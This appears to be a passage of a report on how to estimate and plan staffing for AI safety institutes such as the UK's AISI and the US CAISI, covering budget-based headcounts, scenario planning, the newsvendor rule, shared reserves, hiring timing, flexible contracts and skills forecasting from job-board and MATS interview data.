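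Donated computing power can make a budget look larger than it is. HM Treasury announced £100M for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, supported by up to £200M in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits pay for use of the companies' models and can't be spent on salaries. Dividing £300M by the cost of employing one person would forecast three times as many staff as the £100M could fund.

Set-up costs distort the calculation in the year they fall due. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, appears in the same DSIT table as AISI. Its budget rises from £327M in 2026/27 to £456M in 2027/28 because of a supercomputer payment, then falls to £337M the following year. Dividing each year's budget by the cost of a forecaster would give the Met Office 39% more staff in 2027/28 than in the year before, and most of that increase would disappear a year later.

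For an AI safety body, the largest set-up cost is probably a secure building with its own computers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that setting up CAISI+ would cost $155M to $275M, which is 10 to 18 times CAISI's yearly funding. CAISI could not save that much by leaving posts empty, so such costs need a separate one-off sum. IFP suggests using the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund for one-time investments, but that fund typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for the whole department.

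The headcount from the formula includes support staff, so it overstates how many people will do research. With IFP's support ratios, 33 people would include 28 to 30 technical staff, but the share could be much lower. According to DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), AISI has "over a 100 technical staff", and AISI gives its total as approximately 200. Taken literally, these figures mean close to one other employee for every technical one, although IFP names AISI as a body with support ratios like the ones it uses. Both could be right if "over a 100" means 150, or if many of the others are policy and programme staff whom IFP would count in its workstreams. If CAISI had the mix that AISI's published figures suggest, only about 17 of its 33 people would be technical staff.

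IFP's flat salary also understates senior pay, by an amount IFP doesn't give. If five senior people cost $500,000 each instead of $350,000, for example, the $15M pays for 31 people instead of 33. If four support staff also cost only $200,000 each, the total rises to nearly 33, but only 24 are researchers at the standard rate.

### Time missing from the division

The formula assumes that everyone works, and costs money, for the whole year, but new staff don't. A simple correction is to count each new hire at half a year's cost, assuming that hires are spread evenly through the year.

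A centre with CAISI's $15M, IFP's costs and 20 staff at the start of the year can pay for 33 person-years of work, which leaves 13 after paying the existing staff. If each new hire counts as half a person-year, the centre can hire 26 people. It then ends the year with 46 staff, having spent exactly its budget on 33 person-years of work.

The following year, all 46 people draw a full year's pay and use a full year's computing power, which costs about $21M. If the budget is still $15M, the centre has to find another $6M or lose 13 people. The half-year rule works well for forecasting one year's spending, but the manager should decide how many permanent posts to create using the full cost of each post and the funding for the second year.

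The rule also works poorly with small numbers, because a few late starts can change the average. If all 26 people arrive with three months left in the year, the centre pays each of them for only a quarter of the year and has about $3M unspent. Whether it can keep that money depends on the funder. DSIT says it can move some funding between financial years, and can take money from a programme that underspends and use it elsewhere. At AISI, slow recruitment could therefore reduce staffing in two ways, because researchers start late and because some of the money for their salaries goes to another programme.

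Part-year staff can also distort a cost per person calculated from old accounts. In an invented example, a non-profit with 30 staff has a pay budget of $6M, which looks like $200,000 each. The budget includes $0.6M for people who have yet to join and $0.6M for interns and contractors, so the 30 staff cost $4.8M, or $160,000 each. If the non-profit divides next year's money by $200,000, it will plan for a fifth fewer people than it can afford.

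Attrition reduces the amount of work done. None of the published estimates for CAISI gives a figure for it, so the rates below are assumptions. If 15% of 33 staff leave during the year and each post stays empty for six months, the centre loses about 2.5 FTE and saves about $0.9M in staff costs. It could therefore create two or three more posts than the formula allows and stay within budget on average, but it would overspend in a year when nobody left. A non-profit with reserves can take that risk more easily than a government body, which usually has to stay within the limit its legislature approved.

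Recruiting and training take up existing staff's time. Suppose each hire takes 100 hours of staff time for reading applications, setting tests and interviewing. Twenty-six hires then use 2,600 hours, about 1.6 FTE. If each new person also needs half a day a week from an existing colleague, and new people are present for half the year on average, that is another 1.3 FTE. Together, recruiting and training use the time of nearly three of the original 20 staff, but the formula counts all 20 as full-time researchers. It also does not show whether the centre has enough experienced people to supervise 26 newcomers.

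### Borrowing a budget from a peer

A new organisation often has no cost records, so it takes figures from a similar body. AISI and CAISI are obvious to compare, since they do similar work and have agreed to exchange research and testing. In July 2026, Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

If "more than three times" means only just over three, AISI spends nearly twice as much per head as CAISI. AISI spends about $440,000 per head, if Transformer used the £66M budget at about $1.33 to the pound, and CAISI spends about $240,000. A planner who applied AISI's cost per head to CAISI's $15M budget would forecast 34 people, when CAISI may have 60 or more. Applying CAISI's cost per head to AISI's budget would give a forecast of more than 350 people.

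No published breakdown explains the gap. AISI may spend more on grants and computing power. CAISI may also have borrowed people from partner agencies on "non-reimbursable details", an arrangement IFP mentions in which the lending agency keeps paying the salary. These people count towards the headcount but cost CAISI almost nothing. This is a rare case in which the formula can be compared with a real organisation, and the formula's estimate of 33 people is perhaps half the true figure, though the reported staff numbers are rough.

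Another approach is to match a peer country's share of public spending. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850M a year if it devoted the same fraction of its government budget to an AI evaluation centre as the UK does. By IFP's own cost figures, that would pay for about 1,900 people.

IFP's figure depends on what counts as the government's budget. US federal spending is about $7 trillion a year and total UK public spending about £1.3 trillion, so the US total is roughly four times larger. Four times AISI's budget is about $350M, less than half of IFP's figure. IFP may have left out some UK spending, such as pensions and debt interest, which would make AISI's share look larger, but its article doesn't include the calculation.

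Even with an agreed definition, there is little reason to expect the need for AI testing to grow in proportion to government spending. A new model needs the same tests in Washington as in London, and a country that spends four times as much on its hospitals and army doesn't have four times as many models to test. Some tasks do grow with the size of a government, such as advising its departments on which AI systems to buy, and a budget share might be a sensible guide for those.

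The peer's budget can also change for reasons unrelated to the work being staffed. If the extra £120M brings AISI to £100M a year, IFP's comparison rises from $850M to about $1.3 billion, even though CAISI's work has not changed. A British minister could have used the same kind of comparison to justify cutting AISI in 2025, by pointing to lower US spending.

### What the method is good for

The case for starting from the budget is mostly practical. It is quick, it needs no list of projects, and it produces a number that the organisation can pay for. A task list for CAISI may justify $84M, but the sums that politicians are discussing are mostly smaller. According to Transformer, a rule in the House of Representatives stops lawmakers from using a bill to give an agency more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which for CAISI is currently $20M. With IFP's costs, anyone can work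 out in a few minutes what each sum would mean:

| Yearly funding for CAISI | People it pays for |
|---|---|
| $10M, the 2026 appropriation without the loan | 22 |
| $15M, the 2026 total | 33 |
| $20M, the House ceiling | 44 |
| $27M, the president's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $100M, in a draft bill by two members of Congress | 220 |

Some of these sums have parts that could be rejected separately. The $27M request consists of an $11M base and a $16M expansion for testing new models quickly. If Congress approved only the base, it would pay for 24 people.

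The method also suits research that nobody can describe yet. A bottom-up estimate needs a list of tasks, which a director with three years of funding and a broad remit may not have. The director can still decide how many researchers the money supports, hire good ones, and choose projects with them. Many universities run their research groups roughly this way.

Counting staff from a budget can't show whether there are enough of them. If the number of models that CAISI has to test doubles from 20 to 40, $15M still pays for 33 people, because the formula doesn't include the workload. The reasoning can also become circular when the budget is based on last year's. AISI's £60M was meant to pay for its existing operations, and earlier budgets had determined their size. This process never requires anyone to estimate how many people the risks call for.

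An institute may also be held back by something other than its budget. Transformer reports that the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, and that AI companies have no legal duty to listen to it. It also reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for some of their newest models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. That difference might seem to justify giving CAISI a budget like AISI's, but tripling CAISI's staff would not let it publish its assessments or require companies to listen to it.

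A manager who has to start from the budget can still give some idea of whether it is enough by ranking the work. The centre can list its tasks in order of importance, estimate how many people each one needs, and stop when the total reaches 33. The budget does not cover the remaining tasks, and a minister or a board can then decide whether to pay for them or accept that nobody will do them.

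## Staffing for projects that have not been defined

A director may have to decide which posts to advertise this month when neither a task list nor a budget settles how many people to hire. The budget might cover anywhere from 20 to 35 people, depending on how much is spent on computing power, and there may be no useful task list until the AI companies release their next models. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to study how organisations should run, have worked on similar decisions in shops, hospitals and call centres. Some of their methods apply to AI safety research, though most need figures that nobody in the field has.

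### Planning for several futures

Scenario staffing means describing a few programmes the organisation might be running in a year or so, making a bottom-up estimate for each, and comparing the estimates post by post. The programmes should differ in the kind of work they involve, unlike IFP's limited and equipped versions of CAISI, which are smaller and larger versions of one task list.

Suppose a small institute could spend next year mostly testing new models, mostly researching how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, or mostly advising other governments. These figures are invented:

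| Posts | Testing | Control research | Advising governments | In all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Machine learning researchers | 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Cyber security specialists | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Policy and standards staff | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Operations staff | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 21 | 20 | 12 |

The totals in the bottom row are almost the same, but the mix of jobs is different. If the institute hired for testing and then had to do control research, it would be six researchers short and have seven people in the wrong jobs.

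The institute would need 12 of the posts whichever programme it ran, so it can fill those now. Five more (two engineers, a researcher, a cyber specialist and a policy adviser) appear in two of the three programmes and can come next. Another 17 posts each appear in only one programme. The institute can prepare the job adverts for these and agree in advance what would make it publish them. For instance, it might advertise for the extra cyber specialists once a second company agrees to hand over its models for testing.

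US government agencies have long planned this way. GAO's *Human Capital* (2003) describes how the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), which insures private pensions, used scenarios to work out how its workload, which could rise or fall sharply, might change over five years. In 1999 the Coast Guard wrote five scenarios for 2020 and looked for operating and staffing strategies that would work well in each. After the attacks of September 2001, officials revisited the scenarios and decided to write new long-term ones, plus two that looked only 18 months ahead. Managers at both agencies believed that using several scenarios gave them flexibility. GAO did not evaluate how well this planning worked, so the cases show that ordinary managers can use the method but not that it improves staffing.

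The Coast Guard's experience also shows the main weakness of scenarios, that people plan only for the futures they can think of. Its scenarios were two years old when officials decided they needed more. A safety institute's scenarios will probably become outdated faster, so it seems sensible to write short-range ones and redo them about every six months.

Hiring the shared posts first can also go wrong when one of the other posts takes a long time to fill. If the control programme depends on a rare specialist who takes a year to recruit and vet, the institute may have to start looking now, even though two of its three scenarios do not need that person. The same applies to equipment, which is why the Federation of American Scientists' phased plan for CAISI+ starts procuring the secure computing facility well before recruiting most of the staff.

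### One number when both mistakes cost money

The director eventually has to give the finance team a single hiring number. Hiring too many people wastes money and hiring too few leaves work undone, and the "newsvendor" rule balances the two. It is named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come and can't sell the leftovers the next day. According to *Robust Dynamic Staffing with Predictions* (2025), the economist Francis Edgeworth introduced the idea in 1888, and Kenneth Arrow and others reformulated it in the 1950s.

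The planner needs the cost of one idle post, the cost of one missing person, and the probability of each level of demand. The rule is to hire the smallest number of people that would be enough with a probability of at least

cost of a missing person ÷ (cost of a missing person + cost of an idle post)

Here is an illustrative example. An institute will need 10 people with probability 0.3, 20 with probability 0.4, or 30 with probability 0.3. An idle post costs $350,000 a year, and a missing person costs $700,000. The ratio is 700 ÷ 1,050, or about 0.67. Ten people would be enough 30% of the time and 20 people 70% of the time, so the institute should hire 20. The expected costs confirm this:

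| People hired | Idle posts | Missing people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0 | $7.0M | $7.0M |
| 20 | $1.05M | $2.1M | $3.15M |
| 30 | $3.5M | $0 | $3.5M |

The answer rises to 30 if a missing person costs more than about $817,000, because the ratio then exceeds 0.7. It falls to 10 if a missing person costs less than $150,000.

An institute that leaves a post empty saves the $350,000 it would have cost, so a net loss of $700,000 from a missing person means that the person's work would have been worth $1.05M. Put more simply, a post is worth filling if the value of its work, multiplied by the chance that the institute will need it, is more than the post costs. For each of the 11th to 20th people, that expected value is 70% of $1.05M, or $735,000, well above $350,000. For each of the 21st to 30th, it is 30%, or $315,000, slightly below.

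A small change in the probabilities can therefore change the best number of hires by ten. If the chance of needing 30 people were 34% instead of 30%, the institute should hire 30 instead of 20. Nobody can predict what ministers will want in 18 months precisely enough to tell those two probabilities apart. But mistakes near this boundary are cheap. In the original example, hiring 30 costs only $350,000 more than hiring 20, while hiring 10 costs at least twice as much as either. The director should worry more about ending up with 10 than about choosing between 20 and 30.

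The example also assumes that an idle person produces nothing, which is unlikely in a field full of open problems. If each spare researcher does more than about $50,000 worth of useful work per year, the institute should hire 30. This supports hiring generously in safety research, but a manager could use the same argument to justify almost any number of hires, so it needs evidence of what spare staff have produced.

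Another simplification is that ten missing people cost ten times as much as one. A team that is one person short drops its least important test, but a team that is ten short may have to cancel a programme. Suppose the first five missing people cost $400,000 each and any beyond that cost $1.2M each. The best number in the example is then 25, because the next five hires would only save the least important work. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026), a study of intensive care staffing, uses costs that rise in proportion to the shortage to choose the number of nurses, then separately measures how bad the worst remaining shortages are. A safety institute could make a similar check by asking what it would drop first in its highest-demand scenario.

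The newsvendor rule can also fail to account for work arriving in clumps. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (2014) compared the rule with the best possible staffing for call centres that can pass calls to an outside firm. The rule hired too few people and performed poorly when in-house staff were cheap and the average number of calls was fairly predictable, probably because calls bunch up even when their average is known. New AI models also arrive in clumps, so an institute that can staff 20 evaluations spread over the year may not manage four in the same fortnight.

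### Pricing a test that nobody ran

Everything above depends on how much harm it does to be one person short, and in AI safety that estimate is close to guesswork. Intensive care managers treat being a nurse short as much worse than having one too many, and they usually find out within a shift whether they had enough. A shortage of safety researchers gives managers no such feedback. If nobody tests whether a model helps people make a dangerous pathogen, probably nothing visible will happen, either because the model was harmless or because nobody tried to use it that way. Even if there is an attack, investigators may never learn that a test would have prevented it.

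Operations researchers often estimate the cost of a staff shortage from what the work would cost elsewhere. *The optimality of (s, S) hiring policies in workforce planning* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) sets the cost of each missing person at the price of overtime or outsourcing. If a contractor would do a year of testing for $600,000, then not having an employee to do it costs the institute $250,000, after subtracting the $350,000 saved by not employing someone. In the example, that still means hiring 20. But this only works for tests that a contractor can do. Some tests need access to a company's unreleased model or to classified information, so they have no outside price.

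Another approach is to value the work by multiplying the harm by the chance of preventing it. Suppose a person-year of testing has a 1% chance of finding a serious flaw that everybody else would have missed, there is a 50% chance that someone acts on the finding, and the flaw would cause $500M of harm if nobody did. The person-year is then worth $2.5M, and the institute should hire 30 people. If the harm is $50M, the person-year is worth $250,000, which wouldn't justify the cost of a post even if the institute were certain to need it. Both sets of numbers are invented, and a reasonable person could defend either. The chance that someone acts on the finding also depends on the institute's powers, and may be much lower than 50% for a body like CAISI, which the administration has stopped from publishing its assessments.

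Running this calculation backwards is usually more helpful. The last ten posts in the example are worth filling if each person's work is worth more than about $1.17M a year. If the harm would cost $1 billion, each person's work needs to reduce the chance of it by a little over one in a thousand per year. A director can't know whether it does, but can ask people who have run such tests whether one in a thousand sounds far too high or far too low, and several of them will often agree.

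Running the calculation backwards also gives the shortage cost that a hiring decision implies. A director who accepts these probabilities and hires 20 people is treating being one person short as costing between $150,000 and $817,000. If the same director tells ministers that one missed test could lead to a catastrophe, the staffing plan is inconsistent with that claim.

A staffing forecast also depends on whose losses the forecaster counts. A company that skips a test bears some of the losses from a bad release, through lawsuits, lost customers or a delayed product, but other people bear much of the rest. A company and a government institute could therefore agree on every probability and still arrive at quite different staff numbers.

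### Sharing a reserve between teams

An organisation with several teams can handle uncertain demand with fewer spare staff if it shares them across teams, because the teams are unlikely to be at their busiest at the same time. Operations researchers call this pooling.

Suppose two teams each need 10 people on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so each usually needs between about 6 and 14. If each team keeps its own reserve of one standard deviation, each has 14 people and the organisation has 28. If the teams' needs vary independently, the standard deviation of their combined need is the square root of 4² + 4², or about 5.7. A shared reserve of one standard deviation is then about 6 people instead of 8, which brings the total to about 26.

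The smaller staff is also more likely to be enough. If each team's needs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the pool of 26 covers both teams about 86% of the time. The 28 people in separate teams cover both about 71% of the time, because one team's spare people can't help the other.

The saving depends on the teams' needs being independent, but AI safety teams often become busy for the same reason. If their needs rise and fall exactly together, the shared reserve has to be 8 and the total returns to 28. If the correlation is 0.5, the total is about 27. IFP suggests that CAISI could share some of the work of building evaluations with other agencies, and expects it to develop tests involving chemical, biological or nuclear expertise jointly with the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy. That would save staff in a normal month, but after the release of Claude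 Mythos and GPT-5.5, several government bodies would have wanted the same few evaluators. The White House set up its task force in response to the two models, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to a meeting, and the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks later.

Pooling also assumes that people can do each other's work. Even the separate teams of 14 in the example depend on anyone in a team being able to fill any gap in it. Suppose instead that each team needs five engineers and five subject specialists, that neither group can do the other's work, and that all four needs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 2.8. The organisation then needs just over 31 people if nobody is shared and just under 30 if the two teams share engineers. Pooling saves less than before, and both totals are higher.

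Training people to cover for each other helps, but it takes time. If all 26 people spent half a day a week keeping up with the other team's subject, that would use up the whole saving. Training only the six or so who make up the reserve takes less time. *Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation* (2025) studies a general version of this problem, in which each group of staff can serve only certain kinds of demand and the manager must set each group's size before demand arrives. To use such a model, a planner has to know which people can do which work, and few safety organisations have written that down.

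Using open-ended research teams as the reserve takes more time from research than it may seem to. Researchers with no deadline can help test a new model and then return to their own work, but testing always has a deadline, so it tends to displace the research. If four researchers spend six weeks on testing after each of four releases a year, they spend nearly half the year on it, not counting the time they need to get back into their own problem. An organisation that works this way should count those researchers as partly testers when it reports how many people do research.

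### The value of waiting

A director who is unsure how many people to hire can hire some now and decide about the rest later. Suppose the institute in the newsvendor example finds out after six months whether it needs 10, 20 or 30 people. It hires 20 at the start, and 10 more if it needs 30.

If the extra ten could start immediately, the expected cost would fall from $3.15M to $2.1M, because the institute would be short-handed for only half the year. If they took three months to arrive, it would be about $2.6M. If they took six months, waiting would save nothing, because the year would be over when they arrived. The value of waiting depends on how quickly the organisation can hire, so spending on faster recruitment also makes cautious planning cheaper.

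*Robust Dynamic Staffing with Predictions* studies firms for which waiting to hire works very well. A delivery platform, for example, must decide how many drivers it needs on a given day. Its forecast improves as the day approaches, and gig workers respond quickly, so it can hire in several rounds. Waiting too long is still risky because workers' availability and price change. A research institute faces the same kind of trade-off, but it hires much more slowly, and its forecast may not improve much because a few more months may not be enough to show whether a research idea will work.

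Candidates can also refuse offers. *Hiring Under Uncertainty* (2019) considers an employer that must fill its posts by a deadline, when each candidate accepts an offer with some probability. Suppose an institute needs four people, half of all candidates accept, and each takes two weeks to answer. If it makes four offers at once and replaces each refusal with a new offer, filling all four posts takes about seven weeks on average, even if it has already interviewed enough suitable candidates. A manager who waits until two weeks before the deadline will therefore probably start the project with unfilled posts.

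Competition for people is another reason to hire early. Kuhnen and Oyer (2012), in *Exploration for Human Capital*, treat hiring as a real option, the right to make an investment now or delay it as information arrives. They distinguish between waiting to see how much work there will be and learning how good a particular person is. Their data come from employers recruiting MBA students, whom they can first try out as summer interns. Employers, especially small firms, for which turnover is costly, were more willing to take a chance on students without experience in their industry for internships than for permanent jobs. Where competition for students was stronger, employers made more of their offers at the internship stage.

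The study looks at MBA graduates, who are very different from AI researchers, and at uncertainty over people more than over projects, but its result on competition still seems relevant. The institute loses little by waiting until it knows the programme if it has hundreds of good software engineers to choose from. But if only a few people can run a particular kind of experiment and one of them is looking for a job, waiting means losing that person to an AI company. It then makes sense to hire the person first and shape some of the programme around what they can do.

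Waiting can also save money by letting an organisation recruit several people in one round. Chen and colleagues study an employer that pays a fixed cost for each recruitment round and whose staff each have some chance of leaving in every period. They prove that the cheapest policy is to hire nobody until headcount falls below a lower threshold, then hire enough people to reach an upper one. For example, an institute might wait until it has fewer than 36 staff and then hire enough people to bring the total to 42.

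The gap between the thresholds should depend on the cost of a vacancy. If a recruitment round costs $60,000 in adverts, tests and interviewers' time, and an empty research post costs $700,000 a year, then leaving one post empty for a month costs almost as much as a round. Waiting for a second vacancy before recruiting would be worthwhile only if the second was likely to appear within about a month. Long gaps between rounds make sense for posts where a vacancy is cheap, or for rounds that take a lot of senior researchers' time.

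Chen and colleagues tested a fast way to calculate the thresholds on 1,080 invented cases, and its costs were on average within 0.35% of the lowest possible. This shows that the calculation works, but not how well a real employer would do with it. Their model has one type of employee, a known minimum staff for each period, no limit on hiring and no failed recruitment. It also assumes that employees leave independently of one another, whereas in a research team several people can easily follow a respected leader who leaves.

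### Paying for flexibility

If hiring is slow and dismissal is expensive, the organisation can pay extra for people it doesn't have to keep. *Options for Human Capital Acquisition* (2004) argues that firms will use temporary staff, contractors, internships and outsourcing when they are very uncertain about people and can't easily undo a hire. *Measuring Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (2020) cites interviews with Italian manufacturers, who reported that dismissing someone cost from less than half a month of labour costs to as much as 20 months where there was a conflict. For a researcher who costs $350,000 a year, that is from under $15,000 to more than $580,000.

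The newsvendor example gives a limit on how much extra to pay for temporary workers. Suppose the institute could hire the 11th to 20th people as contractors for six months, then offer them permanent posts if it still needs them. There is a 30% chance that it won't. In that case, permanent staff would be idle for the second half of the year, so using contractors saves 30% of half a year's cost on average. The institute should therefore pay contractors up to 30% more than permanent staff. If they charge 50% more, hiring permanent staff is cheaper, despite the risk of having too many. Folta and Foote add in *Temporary Employees as Real Options* that temporary employment lets an employer see how someone performs before hiring them long term, which could justify paying somewhat more.

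Each arrangement has other costs that don't appear in its price.

Fixed-term posts take as long to fill as permanent ones, and possibly longer, because some candidates won't leave a secure job for two years of work. People also start looking for their next job before the contract ends, so a two-year post may provide only 20 months of full attention. When they leave, the institute loses what they learned about its tests unless it has had them write it down. A tester who hopes to move to an AI company may also be reluctant to criticise it, though it is hard to know how common this is.

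Secondments, in which another employer lends staff, can be very quick, particularly between government bodies whose staff already have security clearance. In the US, Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments let federal agencies borrow people from universities and some other organisations. IFP lists these assignments and loans from partner agencies among the "piecemeal" ways to get CAISI through a year, and thinks such measures wouldn't be enough even for its limited version of the centre. The lender can recall its staff, most likely in a crisis, when the borrower needs them too. Secondees from AI companies know the most about the newest models, but the borrower has to keep them away from tests of their employer's products and from confidential information about its rivals.

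Contractors are the fastest option for a well-defined job, such as building the software for a test that someone else designed. They are much less useful when the job is to work out what to test. *Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization* (2026) says its method can compare temporary workers fairly because their assignments are usually routine or well defined, so differences in results depend mainly on the worker. In research, a good person can spend six months on a problem that turns out to be impossible, and a manager who judged people by results would replace them.

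Contractors also need managing. GAO reviewed PBGC's reliance on contractors in 2000 and recommended that it assess its future staffing needs. PBGC's planners interviewed more than 100 executives, supervisors and staff and found six groups of skills that it was most at risk of lacking within five years. Their examples included managing projects and contracts. An institute that plans to meet uncertain demand with contractors should probably hire someone to manage them before it signs the first contract. Contractors' independence is also a problem, since the firms that know how to test AI models often have AI companies as clients.

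Grants are slow, because the institute has to publish a call, review the proposals and wait for universities to recruit. They also give the institute little control, since a professor with a three-year grant can't drop the project when a new risk appears. But the institute doesn't have to find work for anyone when the money ends, and outside researchers are freer to reach conclusions that the government dislikes. Grants therefore work well for open problems with no deadline but poorly for testing before a release. The institute still needs a few people who understand the subject well enough to use the results.

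The budget could also rise with demand. IFP suggests that other US agencies could buy evaluation work from CAISI under the Economy Act, which allows one federal agency to pay another for services. If the Department of Energy wanted ten extra evaluations, it would pay for them, and CAISI would not have to forecast the request in its own budget. But the money would arrive with the work, several months too late to recruit anyone, so CAISI would still need contractors or spare staff to start the work.

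### Projects that are not on the list

The research closest to a safety institute's problem is on staffing several projects at once with people who have more than one skill. *Stochastic project management* (2018) covers staff who are better at some skills than others and projects with uncertain workloads. When a project needs more time than the staff have, the manager buys in outside help.

An institute could use this approach for the better-understood part of its programme. If it has three sets of tests to build and records of how long similar ones took, a model like this can help decide who should work on which, and how much contractor time to expect. The records matter because the method needs a probability for each possible workload. Without them, those probabilities would be guesses, and a complicated model would not make them more reliable.

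For open research, the assumptions fail more seriously. The model starts from a list of projects, but in safety research a surprising result can create new projects and make others pointless. The model also treats working time as additive, so a less efficient person simply takes longer. That is reasonable for writing software, but several researchers without the right idea don't produce it by working more hours. Outside help is also limited, because the few people who could rescue a difficult project usually have projects of their own.

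Without a list, an institute can still limit how much it commits at a time. Suppose it gives four people to a new question for up to three years, at a full cost of $4.2M. If it reviews the work after one year and expects to stop 60% of such projects then, the expected cost is $1.4M plus 40% of the remaining $2.8M, or about $2.5M. The institute can then start more projects with the same money. It saves this money only if the review does stop projects and the four people have other work to go to. A researcher hired for one narrow question is hard to move when the question closes, so it helps to ask candidates, before hiring them, what else they would want to work on.

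## Forecasting which skills will be needed

An institute that knows it wants 20 people still doesn't know which jobs to advertise. The three possible programmes in the example needed almost the same number of people but different mixes of jobs.

A skills profile lists the skills an organisation expects to need and the number of FTE for each. Planners who have a list of projects can take the profile from the bottom-up estimate. Otherwise, they have to base it on something that changes more slowly than projects do, such as the roles that recur across projects, the staff that similar teams hire, or the broad types of researcher that most teams need in some proportion.

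### Roles that recur

An organisation with a few years of records can add up the skills its past projects used. Suppose a team's last ten projects took 200 person-months, and the team now has to plan ten posts:

| Skill | Projects that used it | Person-months | Posts out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 9 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Designing and analysing experiments | 8 | 64 | 3.2 |
| Cyber security | 3 | 30 | 1.5 |
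| Writing for officials | 6 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Biology | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |

Six of the ten projects needed someone who could write for officials, but that work adds up to just over half a full-time post, so the team should look for the skill in people it hires for other reasons. Only three projects needed cyber security skills, but together they require more than one full-time person.

These records show only what the team did with the people it had. A team without a biologist turns down biology projects or never thinks of them, so its records make it look as if it doesn't need one. The records are also less useful when a team changes direction. The AI Security Institute's earlier projects would have been a poor guide to the skills it needed when it took on criminal misuse in 2025.

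### What similar teams advertise for

A new organisation has no records, so it has to look at other organisations' hiring. The largest public collection covers 3,654 postings in AI safety and security that 540 organisations placed on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board's staff tag each posting with the skills that matter most for it. In an analysis of these postings, research was the most common tag (43%), followed by policy (24%), software engineering (21%), operations (19%) and information security (19%).

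The mix varies a great deal between employers. AISI placed 215 of the 386 postings from public institutions, and subtracting them shows how unusual it is:

| Share of postings that need | AISI (215) | Other public institutions (171) | AI companies (645) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 54% | 40% | 37% |
| Policy | 39% | 75% | 14% |
| Software engineering | 33% | 12% | 39% |

A new government institute planning 20 posts would hire about seven software engineers if it copied AISI's mix of staff and two if it copied the other public institutions. AISI is the better model if the institute will test AI systems itself, and the others are better if it will mainly write rules and advise ministers. So the planner has to know roughly what kind of work the institute will do, even if its projects are not yet defined.

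Many postings carry two or three tags, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Applying AISI's percentages to 20 posts gives 11 researchers, 8 policy people and 7 engineers, a total of 26, because some posts are counted more than once. About 38% of AISI's research postings also required software engineering, and 23% also required policy skills. A planner who treats these as separate jobs will advertise for people with only some of the skills that a single post requires.

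Adverts count vacancies rather than staff, so they overrepresent roles with high turnover. Suppose a team has ten engineers who each stay five years and four testers who each stay one year. It advertises for two engineers and four testers a year, which suggests that it needs twice as many testers as engineers, when it employs two and a half times as many engineers as testers. The job-board figures also leave out some jobs that employers fill without advertising, particularly senior ones. They undercount vacancies when one advert covers several identical posts, and overcount them when employers advertise the same post again because nobody suitable applied. The published percentages pool three years, so they can't show whether demand for a skill was rising or falling.

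### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Job tags describe what people know. Another approach sorts researchers by how they contribute, in the hope that these proportions hold whatever the project turns out to be. The best-known version comes from MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. To decide whom to train, yams, Jones and colleagues (one of them uses a pen name) interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. Their report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), describes three types:

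- Connectors open new lines of research. They link experiments to theory, and they choose which experiments to run on the basis of their own ideas about the problem. They usually take a long time to produce anything useful.
- Iterators run experiments on existing lines of research. They get results quickly, learn from them and start the next experiment.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but their main strength is managing people and projects or communicating the work.

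Few people fit one type perfectly, and experienced researchers tend to be harder to classify. The interviewees' priorities depended on where they worked:

| Employer in 2024 | Highest priority | Next priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations under 10 FTE | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations of 10 to 30 FTE | Amplifiers | Iterators |
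| Independent research, according to its funders | Iterators | Connectors |

AI companies had long backlogs of experiments and wanted Iterators who could get through them. Most small organisations had grown up around one Connector's idea, so they rarely needed another Connector, and their founders usually managed the staff. As an organisation approached about 20 FTE, its founders could no longer manage everyone, and it needed Amplifiers. Universities also mostly wanted Iterators, but they valued Connectors more than the companies or small organisations did.

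A ranking shows which type of person to hire next, which may not be the type needed in the largest numbers. In a comment under the report, one of the authors wrote that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. An organisation of 15 people that wants to hire 12 more in those proportions needs about ten Iterators and two Amplifiers. It should probably hire the Amplifiers first, as the ranking in the table suggests, because the Iterators will need managing when they arrive.

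The low demand for Connectors is the most doubtful of these findings. One reader compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. People with new ideas often start their own organisations, and interviews can't cover organisations that don't exist yet. MATS replied that it had deliberately avoided saying much about new organisations. The report also ranked Iterators first at AI companies, but a researcher at Anthropic objected that managers were his interpretability team's most important hire at the time. He also thought the report undervalued research engineers, who build the software that large experiments run on.

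The types also can't replace the job tags. An Iterator could be an expert in network security or know nothing about it, so "ten Iterators" isn't enough information for a job advert. The interviews covered technical safety research, and MATS left out governance organisations because it did not think it had enough material on them.

The types do give a rough idea of how early to start looking. According to yams and colleagues, organisations often succeed in hiring Amplifiers with little background in AI safety. Iterators from outside the field can need six months or more of further training. Hiring a Connector from outside is nearly impossible, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by spending a long time doing it.

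### What employers expected in 2025

80,000 Hours asked 38 people who run organisations working on advanced AI whom they expected to hire in the coming years, how candidates could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. They said it was hard to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI (*Survey results*, 2025).

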